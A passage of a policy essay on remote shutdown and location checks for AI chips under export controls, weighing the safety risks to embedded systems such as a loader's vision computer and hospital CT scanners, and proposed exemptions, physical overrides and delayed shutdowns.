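The added parts, including those for location checks, also need their own evidence. Someone has to show that the software doesn't delay the AI model, that its network port is secure, and that a failed check changes nothing else. A flaw in an existing Nvidia tool for monitoring GPUs let attackers crash the monitoring without logging in, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. The security company Lava also found badly configured copies of the tool that revealed the models and identifiers of more than 12,000 GPUs to anyone on the internet. Even software that only monitors chips can therefore create security problems, although this tool doesn't check locations and the flaw didn't stop any GPUs.

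### A loader can wait and a scanner may not

If a remote command stopped the illustrated loader's AI chip, the brakes would come on, as they do when the vision computer crashes. Stopping this way is safe except on slopes and in other places where stopping is dangerous. The contractor would lose working time but could perhaps continue at 5 km/h with the radar monitor.

Slowing the loader's chip could be worse than switching it off. If a geofence raised the processing time from 200 to 400 milliseconds, every result would still arrive within the 500-millisecond limit, so no alarm would go off. At 10 km/h, the loader would travel another 56 centimetres before braking. A manufacturer should therefore prefer a chip that stops completely to one that slows without triggering an alarm.

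A CT scanner measures X-rays from many angles, and a computer, often with a GPU, turns the measurements into images. Without that computer, the scanner may collect measurements, but the doctor gets no images. A patient with a suspected stroke can't safely receive a clot-dissolving drug until a scan has ruled out bleeding. Even a short interruption matters when a doctor is guiding a needle by live CT images.

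If a hospital sees 10 patients with bleeding a day and its only scanner is shut down for 12 hours, about five patients would need to be scanned elsewhere. Losing the triage tool would be less serious, because radiologists could still read the scans.

### Conditions that would answer the objection

Exempting embedded products would protect the loader and the scanner if the feature is physically absent or permanently disabled. If the manufacturer sells the same chip to data centres and only turns the feature off in scanners through a setting, an attacker might turn it back on. The exemption would also not protect the CT tool, which runs on a data-centre GPU. Lawmakers could exempt medical servers too, but that would give smugglers a reason to pose as hospitals.

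A local override would let hospital staff keep a chip running in an emergency. It should be a physical switch, because software on a compromised server could block or misuse a software override. Smugglers would also want an unlimited override, so supporters of export control would probably accept only a temporary one, with a record of each use. The hospital would also have to make sure night staff know where the switch is.

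Delaying the shutdown is probably the concession that would weaken export control least. If a chip warned its owner and then ran for another 30 days, the hospital could correct a mistaken order, restore its connection or find a replacement. Export control would lose little, since 30 days is less than 3% of a smuggled chip's three-year working life. The chip must enforce the delay with a clock that an attacker can't move forward.

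With all three conditions in place, a mistaken order or a network failure should rarely interrupt patient care. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the disabling circuit could still bypass both the delay and the override. If the flaw were in the silicon, a software update might not repair it. Nvidia's word "permanent" is fair for a flaw of that kind, but not for a location check that the owner can update or remove.

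A manufacturer can already ask its chip supplier in writing whether any outside party can stop or slow the chip, and what happens when the chip loses its connection. The maker of the CT tool should ask the cloud provider the same questions, because a disabling order could reach the provider's GPUs before the hospital hears of it.
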